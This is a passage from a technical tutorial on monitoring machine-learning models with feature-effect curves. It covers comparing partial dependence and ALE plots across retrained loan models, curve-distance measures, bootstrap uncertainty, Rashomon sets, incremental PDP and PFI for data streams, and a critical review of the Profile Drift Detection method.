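| Only the model: the effects swap | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

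An analyst who draws each model's curve only on its own year's rows sees just the first and last columns. Without the middle columns, she can't tell the first two situations apart, and in the third she sees no change, although the effect of income has reversed for every applicant.

We can write the total change in the curve as a sum of two differences. With $C(\text{model}, \text{rows})$ for a centred curve,

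$$C(\text{new}, \text{new}) - C(\text{old}, \text{old}) = \big[C(\text{new}, \text{old}) - C(\text{old}, \text{old})\big] + \big[C(\text{new}, \text{new}) - C(\text{new}, \text{old})\big]$$

The first bracket is the part due to the model, measured on the old rows, and the second is the part due to the rows. The analyst could instead change the rows first and measure the model's part on the new rows. If both models are additive, the order doesn't matter, because the rows don't affect the shape. With interactions, the order can matter a great deal. In the third situation, the model's part is a change in slope of −2 on the old rows and +2 on the new ones. She should report both, because averaging them would give zero and hide the reversal again.

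When they disagree, separate curves for each group usually give a clearer answer. The old model has a slope of +2 for personal loans and −2 for business loans, and the new model has the opposite slopes. These slopes don't depend on the share of each loan type, so a change in the mix of loans can't explain the reversal.

Running both models on the same rows also makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose retraining changes the model only slightly, from $2\,x_1x_2$ to $2.2\,x_1x_2$. With 75% personal loans, the PDP's slope rises from 1 to 1.1. If the analyst computes the curves from separate samples of 100 applicants, the difference between the slopes has a standard error of about 0.26, much larger than the true difference of 0.1. If she uses the same 100 applicants for both, the standard error is about 0.02, because having too many of one loan type by chance affects both curves almost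 equally.

Either model may have to extrapolate on the other year's rows. If the lender launched business loans only this year, the old model had none in its training data, and its curve for them means little. The analyst could then limit the comparison to kinds of applicants that occur in both years, and describe separately how the new model handles business loans.

### Limits on how far a curve can move

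Baniecki and colleagues prove upper limits on how much a curve can change. For a frozen model and new rows, the limit for the PDP is

$$\big|\mathrm{PD}_j(x;\, p) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x;\, p')\big| \;\le\; 2B \cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_{-j},\, p'_{-j})$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the distributions of applicants in the two years and $B$ is the largest size that a prediction can have. The total variation distance, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, is the largest difference between the shares that the two distributions give to any group of cases, here ignoring feature $j$. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common.

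The frozen loan model reaches this limit. Its predictions have no overall bound, but Baniecki and colleagues note that $B$ can be set separately at each $x$. At an income of $x_1$, no prediction exceeds $2|x_1|$ in absolute value. The share of personal loans fell from 75% to 25%, so the total variation distance is 0.5 and the limit is $2 \times 2|x_1| \times 0.5 = 2|x_1|$. The PDP moved from $x_1$ to $-x_1$, a change of exactly $2|x_1|$.

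For most models, the curve moves much less than the limit. If predictions lie between 0 and 100 and the distribution of applicants shifts by 0.05, the formula gives a limit of 10 points. Subtracting 50 from every prediction halves $B$ without changing the difference between the curves, so the true maximum is 5 points. An additive model's centred curve wouldn't move at all.

The limit for the ALE curve depends on slopes instead of predictions:

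$$\big|\mathrm{ALE}_j(x;\, p) - \mathrm{ALE}_j(x;\, p')\big| \;\le\; 2L\,(x - x_{\min}) \cdot \max_z d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_{-j \mid z},\, p'_{-j \mid z}\big)$$

$L$ is the steepest slope of the model, $x_{\min}$ is the left end of the curve, and $p_{-j \mid z}$ is the distribution of the other features among applicants whose income is $z$. The limit grows from left to right because the curve adds up local differences. A change in the applicants at low incomes can therefore also move the curve at high incomes, which is another reason to compare ALE curves by their slopes at a given income. The result doesn't apply to models with jumps, such as decision trees, because their slopes have no upper limit.

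When the model changes and the rows stay the same, the PDP can move by no more than the largest difference between the two models' predictions. That maximum is taken over all combinations of feature values, including ones that never occur, so the PDPs may not be close even if the models agree closely on real applicants. The ALE curve can move by no more than the largest difference between the models' slopes among realistic cases, multiplied by the distance from the left end.

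Baniecki and colleagues also tested how far curves move in practice. They used trained neural networks from a public benchmark, including one that predicts whether borrowers will repay their credit within two years. To change the rows, they either added random noise or used a search algorithm to find the changes that moved the curve most. In most cases, the search could drastically alter the curves for a diabetes model, but it was much less successful on a synthetic dataset. PDPs were more stable on average than marginal plots.

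Baniecki and colleagues added random noise to a network's weights, one layer after another. On many of the six datasets, the ALE curves changed much less than the PDPs did. They count this against ALE, since a curve that describes a model should change when the model does. However, adding noise to the weights is very different from retraining, so the experiment does not show that an ALE curve would miss a reversal caused by retraining. In the loan example with the swapped effects, the ALE curve reverses just as the PDP does.

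### Measuring the distance between two curves

An analyst with 30 features and four curves for each will want a number that tells her which plots to look at first. Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, compare three. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two curves and the grid runs from $a$ to $b$, the L2 distance measures the gap between their heights:

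$$d(g_1, g_2) = \sqrt{\int_a^b \big(g_1(z) - g_2(z)\big)^2\,dz}$$

The second measure applies the same formula to the slopes, $g_1'$ and $g_2'$. The third, which Kobylińska and colleagues introduce, is the profile disparity index (PDI), the share of the range in which one curve rises and the other does not, or one falls and the other does not:

$$\mathrm{PDI}(g_1, g_2) = \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn} g_1'(z) \neq \operatorname{sgn} g_2'(z)\big]\,dz$$

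Here sgn is +1 for a rising curve, −1 for a falling one and 0 for a flat one. The index is 0 if the curves always move in the same direction and 1 if they never do.

Suppose the old curve is $2x$ and incomes run from −2 to 2. The table compares it with four possible new curves, including the U-shaped one from earlier.

| New curve | L2 distance | L2 distance after centring | L2 distance of slopes | PDI |
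|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x + 5$ (vertical shift) | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-2x$ (reversal) | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 1 |
| $\sqrt{2}\,(x^2-1)$ (U-shape) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| $6x$ (three times as steep) | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 0 |

For example, the gap between the curves for the reversal is $4x$. The integral of $16x^2$ from −2 to 2 is 85.3, and its square root is 9.2. Dividing this by 2, the square root of the range's length, gives a typical gap of 4.6 points. This number is easier to interpret, and it doesn't grow just because the analyst uses a wider grid.

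Without centring, the L2 distance ranks a harmless-looking shift above a reversal. Centring fixes this, but both versions still give the same value for a reversal as for a tripling of the slope, because the new line is equally far from the old one in both cases. The distance between the slopes is also the same. Only the PDI differs, because it ignores size. It would be 0 if the slope rose from 2 to 200, and 1 if it changed from 0.1 to −0.1, a reversal that hardly affects anyone. The analyst therefore needs the PDI for direction and the centred L2 distance for size.

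In *datadriftR*, Dar and Cavus (2024) use the three distances to trigger drift alarms. They too found the PDI alone insufficient in some cases.

The PDI also works poorly on curves with steps. Kobylińska and colleagues compared the measures on eight kinds of pairs of curves, with 100 noisy pairs of each kind. The index was 0 for smooth curves that both rose, even when their slopes differed, and usually 1 for curves with opposite directions. But when one curve was a straight line and the other a staircase that followed it, the index was high, because a staircase is flat almost everywhere. They suggest using the L2 distance for such curves.

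Decision trees, forests and gradient boosting produce curves made of steps, so two similar curves can have a high PDI. Suppose two versions of a tree both predict more repayment at higher incomes. The grid has 20 intervals, and each curve rises in five of them and is flat in the rest. If the steps fall in different intervals, the two curves disagree in 10 of the 20, and the PDI is 0.5, the same as for a line that becomes a U. The analyst can reduce this problem by measuring the slopes over wider intervals, so that each contains a step from both curves.

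The choice of grid also determines how much each applicant counts. Suppose incomes run from 0 to $200,000, 95% of applicants earn less than $100,000, and the effect of income has reversed only above that amount. The index is 0.5 with equal steps but 0.05 with quantiles, because only 5% of applicants are in the affected range. The first number is useful for finding out where the curves differ, and the second for judging how many people the difference affects. For categories such as loan purpose, which have no slope, Kobylińska and colleagues use the distance between the lists of average predictions.

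Their own application shows why the analyst should look at the plots before drawing conclusions from an index. They trained models to predict whether 101 patients with a rare and often fatal inflammatory syndrome would survive for six months. The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.81, meaning it gave a random survivor a better prognosis than a random non-survivor 81% of the time. Several gradient-boosting models scored above 0.77, a small difference given so few patients. The PDI between the forest and two of the boosting models was over 0.5 for platelet count and a measure of clotting time.

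In the plots, all three models predicted low survival for patients with very few platelets. As platelet counts rose, the forest's curve quickly levelled off, while the other two continued to vary. The boosting models' predicted survival also dropped from 70–80% at normal clotting times to below 60% when clotting took longer than 40 seconds. The models had learned different things about these patients, but an index above 0.5 does not by itself mean that two models have opposite effects. At least for platelets, much of the high index could come from one curve being flat where the others were not.

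If opposite effects cancel out and leave both PDPs flat, as happened when the two kinds of loan were equally common, none of the distances will show a change. If an ICE plot shows both rising and falling curves, the analyst should calculate the distances separately for each group.

### Differences that arise by chance

If two models give different curves on the same rows, they treat applicants differently, and no test is needed to show that. It is less certain that the difference reflects a change in the world, because the old model's curve would also have been somewhat different if the lender had trained it on another sample of loans from the same year.

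The analyst can estimate this variation by refitting the model on, say, 100 bootstrap samples. Each sample has as many rows as the training data and is drawn from it at random, with repeats allowed. She trains a model on each sample with the usual settings and calculates its curve on the fixed reference rows and grid. At each grid value, the middle 95% of the curves' heights form an interval. These intervals are usually wider than those in the section on computing curves, which covered only the choice of reference rows for one fixed model. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues discuss this source of uncertainty in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (2023).

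In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) applied refitting to survey answers from 34,646 adults in Brazil. They trained 100 random forests on bootstrap samples and drew the average PDP with a 95% band. The predicted risk of depression fell steadily with age and peaked among people who answered between about 1 and 3 a.m. The bands were wider at older ages in some groups, probably because few older people took part. The paper describes the forests as a set of equally good models but sets no accuracy threshold, so the bands show only how sensitive the curves are to the sample.

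For the lender's original linear model, we can calculate the interval directly. The average squared error was 100 and income has a variance of 1, so with 1,000 loans, the standard error of the slope is $10/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.32. A 95% interval around a slope of 5 runs from about 4.4 to 5.6. The difference between the slopes of two models trained on separate samples of this size has a standard error of 0.45, so if the true slope hadn't changed, the two estimates would differ by less than 0.88 in 95% of cases. The change from 5 to −5 is far larger than that, but a change from 5 to 5.5 could easily be due to chance.

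Checking by eye whether the intervals overlap is a stricter test than this calculation. The intervals of two such models stop overlapping only when their slopes differ by more than 1.24. Slopes of 5 and 6 would have overlapping intervals, although a difference of 1 is larger than chance would usually produce. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence that the models differ, but the models may also differ when the intervals overlap.

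Comparing whole curves also risks false alarms, because an interval that is right 95% of the time at each grid value will fail somewhere along the curve more than 5% of the time. The analyst can avoid this by testing a single distance. She refits the old model many times on last year's data, measures the centred L2 distance between pairs of refitted curves, and finds the value that 95% of these distances fall below. If the distance between the old and new models' curves is greater than this value, retraining on similar data would rarely explain it. With 30 features, one or two will still exceed the threshold by chance, so a feature that barely exceeds it is worth checking again before anyone acts on it.

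Repeatedly refitting one type of model does not measure the variation that arises when the lender switches to another type. This variation can be larger than the variation between samples.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Performance is not enough*, constructed a striking example. They simulated 1,000 rows with three features that each had a correlation of 0.9 with the other two. The outcome was

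$$Y = \sin\!\left(\frac{3x_1 + x_2}{5}\right) + \text{noise}$$

so $x_3$ had no effect on it. They trained four types of model and chose the settings and random seeds so that all four were equally accurate on separate test data. Each explained 72.9% of the variance in the outcome ($R^2 = 0.729$) and had a root mean squared error of 0.354. They call the models the Rashomon quartet, after the film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The PDPs for $x_3$ were all different:

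| Model | PDP for $x_3$ | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | falls slightly | small negative coefficient, not statistically significant |
| Decision tree | flat | the tree split only on $x_1$ |
| Random forest | rises | each tree considers a random choice of features, so $x_3$ often stands in for $x_1$ |
| Neural network | changes direction | none |

The models also differed in how they used $x_2$. The tree did not use it, while the neural network gave it about as much weight as $x_1$. Bootstrap intervals around the PDPs overlapped at few values, so refitting the same types of model on new samples would not have removed the differences.

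The quartet shows why analysts should be cautious about interpreting a curve that has changed after retraining. A lender that replaced its linear model with a random forest could see a feature's effect go from slightly negative to positive, even if accuracy stayed the same and the data had not drifted.

The models in the quartet have equal accuracy but different feature importances. The tree never uses $x_3$, so its PFI for that feature is zero, while the forest relies on $x_3$ noticeably, so an importance score would have revealed the difference. The example is also deliberately extreme, because Biecek and colleagues designed the data to make the models diverge. With correlations of 0.9, the PDPs average over many unrealistic rows, and the researchers suggest examining such relationships with ALE curves or marginal plots.

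A smaller example in their appendix compares two models with equal accuracy and equal feature importance, although they don't calculate the importance. It has one feature, $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and they chose an outcome that rises steeply near zero and more gently further out. They fit a straight line through zero and a tree with a single split at zero. The best line is about $1.27x$, and the best tree predicts −0.73 when $x$ is negative and +0.73 when it is positive. Both models have an average squared error of 0.041.

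Both fits minimise squared error, so the formula for retrained models applies and PFI is twice the variance of the predictions. That variance is 0.536 for both the line and the tree, so both have a PFI of 1.07. An analyst switching between them would find the same accuracy and the same importance. But raising the feature from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the line's prediction by about 1 and leaves the tree's unchanged. The example also shows the PDI at its worst, because with a grid of 20 intervals the index would be 0.95 although neither curve ever falls.

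These examples are synthetic. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) studied how often good models disagree on real data. They used software that automatically trains many models and normally keeps only the best. They ran it on 35 regression datasets, training up to about 20 models on each in six minutes, and kept every model whose error was within 5% of the lowest. They averaged these models' PDPs and used bootstrap samples of the models to draw a 95% interval around the average. Then they checked how much of the best model's curve lay inside the interval.

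Six datasets had only one model within the 5%. On 15 of the other 29, less than 70% of the best model's curve was inside the interval. This may not mean that the models disagree much, because the interval is for the average curve and gets narrower as the number of models grows. With 21 models, it extends about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the average, and a typical single model would be inside it about a third of the time. With two models, it reaches from one curve to the other, so it should nearly always contain the best one. Cavus and colleagues report that the best model's curve was inside less often on datasets where a larger share of the models performed well, with a rank correlation of −0.53. They attribute this to greater diversity among good models, but the narrowing of the interval may account for much of it.

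One of their plots shows a disagreement that doesn't depend on the width of the interval. On a forest fire dataset, 21 of the 22 models were within 5% of the best. The best model's PDP for temperature fell slightly, while the average PDP of the 21 models clearly rose. Someone who read only the best model's curve would have concluded that hotter weather slightly reduces the predicted damage.

A later study, *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026), extends the method to classification and to synthetic data with known effects. It reports that the average curve of the near-best models was closer to the true PDP than the best model's curve was, especially when the data were noisy or the features interacted in complex ways. The average is therefore useful for learning about the world, but a lender that makes its decisions with one model needs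 to know that model's curve, even if it is unusual.

An analyst comparing two versions of a model can learn more from the individual feature-effect curves of the near-best models than from their average. If a feature's curve reverses direction between last year's version and this year's, the analyst can plot the near-best models' curves for last year's data before attributing the reversal to drift. If some of those curves already rise while others fall, this year's retraining may simply have selected a different near-best model.

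## Tracking effects while a model is in use

The comparisons so far apply when the analyst retrains the model on a known date and keeps both versions. A continuously updated model may go through thousands of versions in a day, too many to compare one by one. A frozen model has only one version, but the relationship it learned may go out of date long before anyone retrains it. In both cases, the analyst needs measures she can update as new rows arrive.

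### A running importance score

*Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* proposes a version of PFI that uses one row at a time. When an applicant's outcome arrives, the method replaces the applicant's income with an earlier applicant's, measures how much this raises the loss, and mixes the result into a running average:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{PFI}_{t-1} + \alpha\,\big[L(y_t,\, f_t(x'_j, x_{t,-j})) - L(y_t,\, f_t(x_t))\big]$$

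Here $x'_j$ is the borrowed income, and the smoothing parameter $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rows lose weight. The running average behaves roughly like a plain average of the last $2/\alpha - 1$ rows, so an $\alpha$ of 0.001 corresponds to about 2,000 rows and an $\alpha$ of 0.01 to about 200. Values in this range worked reasonably well in the paper's experiments.

The borrowed incomes come from a small store of earlier rows. In a test on electricity prices, the experimenters swapped the values of the most important feature with those of another feature. The running score stayed close to ordinary PFI when the store favoured recent rows. When all earlier rows were equally likely to be selected, the method kept borrowing outdated values, and the score was wrong.

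A running score can reveal a reversal that a yearly check would miss. Suppose outcomes arrive immediately and the effect of income reverses overnight. The model keeps its old slope of +5 for a while, then switches to −5. PFI is 50 before the reversal, −50 until the model adapts, and 50 afterwards. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the running score falls to about 32 if the model takes 200 rows to adapt, but only to 48 if it takes 20. Random variation gives the score a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the analyst would notice the first dip but probably not the second. In both cases the score climbs back to 50 and never shows whether the effect is now positive or negative.

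An earlier method, *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (2022), uses a drift detector to detect when the model has changed, then calculates the difference in each feature's importance. According to the iPFI paper, these explanations are delayed. They also would not show the reversal in income's effect, because the difference in income's importance would be zero once the model had learned the reversal. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) provides a continually updated version of SAGE, an importance score based on Shapley values.

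### A running effect curve

Muschalik and colleagues apply the same idea to the PDP. Their incremental PDP (iPDP) replaces the plain average of ICE curves with a running average. For each new applicant, the method takes five steps:

1. Find the current range of incomes, for example the lowest and highest of the last 2,000, and spread $m$ values evenly across it. These are the evaluation points, $\tilde{z}_{t,1}, \dots, \tilde{z}_{t,m}$.
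2. Set the new applicant's income to each evaluation point and run the current model. The results form the applicant's ICE curve.
3. Mix the heights of this ICE curve into the running heights.
4. Mix the evaluation points into the running grid in the same way.
5. Correct both for the start of the stream.

If $h_{t,k}$ is the running height at point $k$ and $z_{t,k}$ is its position on the income axis, steps 3 and 4 are

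$$h_{t,k} = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1,k} + \alpha\, f_t(\tilde{z}_{t,k},\, x_{t,-j})$$

$$z_{t,k} = (1-\alpha)\,z_{t-1,k} + \alpha\,\tilde{z}_{t,k}$$

The next table shows one update after the lender's model has reversed. It uses $\alpha = 0.1$, much larger than usual, to make the change visible.

| Income | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running curve so far | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| New applicant's ICE curve | 88 | 83 | 78 |
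| Updated running curve | 76.3 | 80.3 | 84.3 |

The slope of the running curve falls from 5 to 4. More updates like this would turn the curve over.

Step 5 is necessary because the running values start at zero. If every prediction is 80 and $\alpha$ is 0.001, the running height after 100 rows is 7.6. The method divides the heights and the grid by $1 - (1-\alpha)^t$, which is 0.095 after 100 rows. This brings the height back to 80.

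The grid has to move because virtual drift can change the range of incomes. To track the highest recent income without keeping all 2,000 values, the method discards every stored income that is lower than a later one, since it can no longer become the maximum. To leave out extreme incomes, an analyst can place the evaluation points between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which the method estimates from a small sample of recent rows. If the sample holds 100 values and each new value has a 5% chance of replacing the oldest, it covers roughly the last 2,000 rows.

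Each update takes $m$ model evaluations per feature. Recomputing a PDP from the last 2,000 rows after every update would take 2,000 times as many.

### What the theorems guarantee

Muschalik and colleagues prove four theorems about iPDP.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the data may both change | The expected running height is a weighted sum of past PDP heights, with more weight on recent ones |
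| 2 | Fixed model, independent rows from one distribution, fixed evaluation points | The start correction removes the bias exactly |
| 3 | As in theorem 2, but the evaluation points may move, provided the model is linear over the range that each one covers | The expected running height equals the true PDP at the running grid point |
| 4 | Fixed model and independent rows from one distribution | The variance is at most proportional to $\alpha$; if the model is also locally linear, so is the upper limit on the chance of an error above any given size |

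Only the first theorem covers a model that changes, and it sets no limit on the distance between the running curve and the current model's PDP. That distance depends on $\alpha$. After a sudden reversal from +5 to −5, the slope of the running curve $s$ rows later is

$$-5 + 10\,(1-\alpha)^s$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the curve respond faster but also makes it noisier. The proof of theorem 4 shows that the variance of a height is at most $\sigma^2 \alpha/(2-\alpha)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the ICE curves at the evaluation points. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 10 points for predictions at a given income.

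| $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of a running height | Rows until a reversed curve is flat | Rows until 90% of the change has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 70 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 690 | 2,300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 6,900 | 23,000 |

With $\alpha = 0.001$, the curve would be flat about 690 rows after the reversal. An analyst who looked at it then might conclude that the model ignored income, although the model used income both before and after the reversal. She should therefore look at several successive curves before interpreting any one of them.

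The assumption of local linearity in theorems 3 and 4 matters when the range moves. Suppose a fixed model adds 5 points for each unit of income up to 4 and nothing beyond that. If an evaluation point moves from an income of 0 to an income of 8, its height on the true curve goes from 0 to 20. When the old and new positions have equal weight, the running grid point is at an income of 4 with a height of 10, but the true height there is 20. The error disappears once the old rows have lost their weight.

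Theorem 4 also assumes that rows are independent. Consecutive rows in a stream, such as hourly electricity prices, are often similar, and the running curve is then noisier than the formula suggests.

Muschalik and colleagues checked the method on a fixed neural network that predicted California house prices. They turned the data into a stream and used $\alpha = 0.01$. For longitude, the feature they plotted, iPDP and the ordinary PDP were almost identical.

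The theorems concern how well iPDP approximates a PDP, so iPDP has the same weaknesses as a PDP. It extrapolates when features are correlated, and it mixes changes in the model with changes in the applicants. For the frozen loan model $2\,x_1x_2$, the running curve would reverse as the mix of loans changed, just as the yearly curve did. The analyst can prevent this by keeping a separate running curve for each type of loan, and the two slopes would then stay at +2 and −2. This takes no extra model evaluations, because each new applicant's ICE curve goes into the average for that applicant's loan type. A curve for a rare type would take longer to respond, because it changes only when an applicant of that type arrives.

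### The hyperplane experiment

To show what a curve can add to an importance score, Muschalik and colleagues simulated a stream with two normally distributed features. The outcome is 1 if a weighted sum of the features, plus noise, is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The settings change after 20,000 rows:

| | Feature 1, before | Feature 1, after | Feature 2, before | Feature 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
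| Mean | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Variance | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Coefficient | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

They trained a Hoeffding adaptive tree, a decision tree that learns row by row and can replace branches when the data change. They ran iPFI and iPDP alongside it, with $\alpha = 0.001$ for iPDP and 20 evaluation points between the lowest and highest of the last 2,000 values. The running curve for feature 1 changed from rising to falling, and its evaluation points moved to the new range.

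The paper introduces the experiment with the incorrect claim that the importance scores do not allow the drift to be detected. Its discussion of the results correctly says that a drift detector might well find the change from the iPFI scores or from the model's performance, but that the scores cannot show the new range or the new direction.

The table of settings shows why. The drift produces the same stream as swapping the two features' columns would. Feature 1's contribution to the weighted sum has a variance of 1² × 20 = 20 before the drift and 0.5² × 40 = 10 afterwards. If we ignore the noise, shuffling feature 1 would make a perfect classifier wrong in about 36% of cases before the drift and 25% after it. For feature 2, the numbers are reversed. Once the tree has adapted, an analyst should see the two importance scores cross. Even without a model, she would see the averages of both features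 change by 100.

The experiment therefore shows that a curve reveals the direction of an effect, but not that an importance score can stay constant while the effect reverses. A cleaner test would give both features a mean of zero, keep their distributions fixed, and change only the coefficient of feature 1, from 1 to −1. By the mirror argument from the section on unmoved scores, both importance scores would return to their old values once the tree had relearned, while the curve for feature 1 would be upside down. The running PFI might still dip while the tree was relearning.

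The sudden jump in the averages also stretches the moving grid. For the next 2,000 rows, the grid covers both old values of feature 1 around 100 and new ones around 200. Nearly half of the 20 evaluation points fall in the gap between them, where there are no rows and the tree has to extrapolate. This makes the curve hard to trust during that period.

### Setting an alarm on the curve

A person can't monitor a curve that changes with every row, so Muschalik and colleagues tested an automatic alarm. They used *elec2*, a standard set of 45,312 records from the New South Wales electricity market, where the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. The model was an adaptive random forest of ten trees, which learns continuously. They ran iPDP with ten evaluation points and $\alpha = 0.001$.

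One feature, *vicprice*, is zero in every record up to about number 20,000 and varies after that. The alarm picked out several moments when the model's use of this feature seemed to have changed, and the paper plots the curve at three of them:

| Records processed | Effect of *vicprice* on the prediction |
|---|---|
| 22,293 | none |
| 35,893 | U-shaped |
| 43,957 | closer to linear, over a wider range |

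The plots show the analyst much more than an importance score would, but the alarm that selects them again depends on a single number. Muschalik and colleagues reduce each curve to its deviation from its own average, which is the importance score of Greenwell and colleagues. They pass this number to ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer averages in a stream. In this stream the number had to change, because an effect appeared where there had been none.

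ADWIN is less certain to detect a reversal, because this score is the same before and after. The score does fall to zero in between, as the running curve becomes flat while changing direction. ADWIN might detect this dip, but the dip occurs only because the curve lags behind the model. If the analyst recomputed an ordinary PDP after each update and the model switched at once, the score would not dip.

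She could avoid the problem by giving the detector a signed number, such as the height at the right end of the curve minus the height at the left end. In the lender's example, this difference, measured between incomes of −1 and 1, would change from +10 to −10. The difference is zero for a symmetric U, because its ends are equally high, so she would also need a measure of shape. The centred L2 distance between the running curve and a stored one covers both cases if she first interpolates the two curves to the same grid.

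iPDP and iPFI are now part of a common framework. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, combine the incremental versions of PFI, SAGE and the PDP. They presented it at a workshop on time series and data streams in September 2024. The framework includes memory-saving ways to store recent rows, such as the sampling that favours recent data in iPFI. An analyst who tracks scores and curves together can see from the score that something has happened and from the curve what it was.

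### Profile Drift Detection

Muschalik and colleagues apply their alarm to a model that keeps learning. Dar and Cavus (2024), in *From XAI to MLOps*, the later version of their *datadriftR* paper, use effect curves to decide when to retrain a model that is otherwise frozen. Their method, Profile Drift Detection (PDD), works as follows:

1. Train a model on the first part of the data and find its most important feature by PFI.
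2. Draw that feature's PDP on the training rows and on a test set. The PDI, the L2 distance and the L2 distance of the slopes between these two curves become the thresholds.
3. Draw the model's PDP on each new batch of rows and measure its three distances from the test-set curve.
4. If all three exceed their thresholds, raise an alarm, add the batch to the training data, retrain the model and draw a new reference curve.

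For logistic regression, they left the PDI out of the rule and multiplied the other two thresholds by five. The curve of a logistic regression without interaction terms either rises everywhere or falls everywhere. Two curves from the same model therefore have a PDI of zero, so an alarm that required a higher value would never go off.

Dar and Cavus tested PDD on six datasets, with logistic or linear regression, decision trees and random forests. After the initial training and test sets, they divided the rest of each stream into 10, 20 or 30 batches. They compared PDD with established detectors that monitor the model's errors. One of these, KSWIN, tests whether recent values in a stream have a different distribution from older ones.

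PDD did well on some of the data. On *elec2* with 30 batches, the random forest averaged 74.5% accuracy with PDD, which raised three alarms, and 73.7% with KSWIN, which retrained it after every batch. On a synthetic dataset called SEA, all methods achieved between about 82% and 85%. PDD found no drift there with logistic regression, so the model was never updated, but its accuracy was still within about one percentage point of the model that KSWIN retrained after every batch. PDD's accuracy on SEA is therefore little evidence of how well it detects drift.

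The results on the Hyperplane dataset, which is also synthetic, were much worse. With 30 batches, PDD left all three models close to guessing:

| Model | Accuracy on training set | Accuracy on test set | Later accuracy with PDD (alarms) | Later accuracy with KSWIN (alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.52 (0) | 0.83 (18) |
| Decision tree | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.49 (1) | 0.82 (19) |
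| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.51 (0) | 0.79 (22) |

Dar and Cavus suggest overfitting as the likely reason, citing the gap between training and test accuracy. This may partly explain the random forest's results. It is much less convincing for the logistic regression, which had little room to overfit with 2,285 training rows and at most three features. The decision tree was right in only 43% of the 572 test cases. If the two classes are about equally common, that is too far below 50% to be chance, and overfitting alone would not make a model worse than random guessing. A more likely cause is that the relationship between the features and the outcome changed between the training and test periods.

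The design of PDD suggests why it missed such a change, although this is an inference from the algorithm, not a finding of the paper. Both curves in every comparison come from the same model, because PDD retrains only after an alarm. A PDP contains no outcomes, so if the features keep the same distribution while the outcome starts to depend on them differently, the two curves differ only by chance. PDD can therefore respond to virtual drift, and to real drift that happens to come with it, but to detect real drift alone it would need to retrain the model before an alarm. KSWIN had access to the errors, so it could detect the increase in them.

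Dar and Cavus present it as an advantage that PDD doesn't depend on outcomes, because it can raise an alarm while accuracy is still high. But the alarm shows that the curve looks different on the new rows. As in the earlier loan example, this can happen when only the mix of applicants has changed.

On a synthetic regression dataset, PDD raised between one and three alarms with a linear model. This is hard to explain, because in a linear model without interactions, any two PDPs for the same feature are parallel, so the distance between their slopes is zero and should never trigger an alarm. Rounding errors or different grids for different batches might have caused the alarms.

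Dar and Cavus also report only the number of alarms and the average accuracy, not how many alarms were correct or how late they came. KSWIN raised more alarms than PDD on most of the data, but we can't tell how many of them were false. Dar and Cavus note that PDD monitors only the most important feature, so it can miss a change in any other, and that it is impractical for outcomes with more than two classes. They also note that the PDI is unstable on short grids, where a single disagreement among five points already gives 0.20.

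Dar and Cavus have published an R package with these tools. Its guide, *Drift Detection with datadriftR*, states that PDPs capture the change in the relationship between features and target when concept drift (another name for real drift) occurs. This is true only after a model has learned from the new outcomes. An analyst can therefore use a detector that monitors errors to decide when to retrain, then use the package's three distances to compare the old and new models' curves on the same rows. Dar and Cavus also suggest using PDPs to explain how a model's predictions have changed after retraining.

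### A monitoring routine

The lender's analyst can routinely use importance scores to test the model against outcomes and curves to record what each version does. When she puts a model into use, she stores it along with the reference data, the grid, the curves for each feature and for any important groups, and the thresholds from refitting. She will need the old model to run both versions on the same rows later.

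When a year's outcomes arrive, she calculates the old model's average loss and PFI on the new loans. She should do this before retraining, because successful retraining removes the evidence that a negative PFI would provide. Then she retrains, draws both models' curves on both sets of reference rows, and measures the distances between the curves. She stores the scores and curves with the date and model version.

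If the old model had a PFI of −50 for income and the new one has a reversed curve, the two records support each other. If the old model's PFI was still close to 50 but the new model's curve is reversed, there was no sign in the data that the old effect was wrong. She should then check for a mistake in the data, a change in the type of model or a different near-best model before attributing the reversal to drift.

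For a continuously updated model, an analyst would keep running importance scores and feature-effect curves, and save a copy of the model regularly, such as once a day. When an alarm goes off, she can run the copies from before and after the alarm on the same reference rows. This separates a change in the model from a change in the applicants, which the running curve can't do.

The table gives the cost for 30 features, with 2,000 rows in each sample, 20 grid values and ten shuffles per feature.

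| Occasion | Measure | Outcomes needed? | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive | Average loss and PFI | Yes | 602,000 |
| Model retrained | PDPs of both models on both samples | No | 4.8 million |
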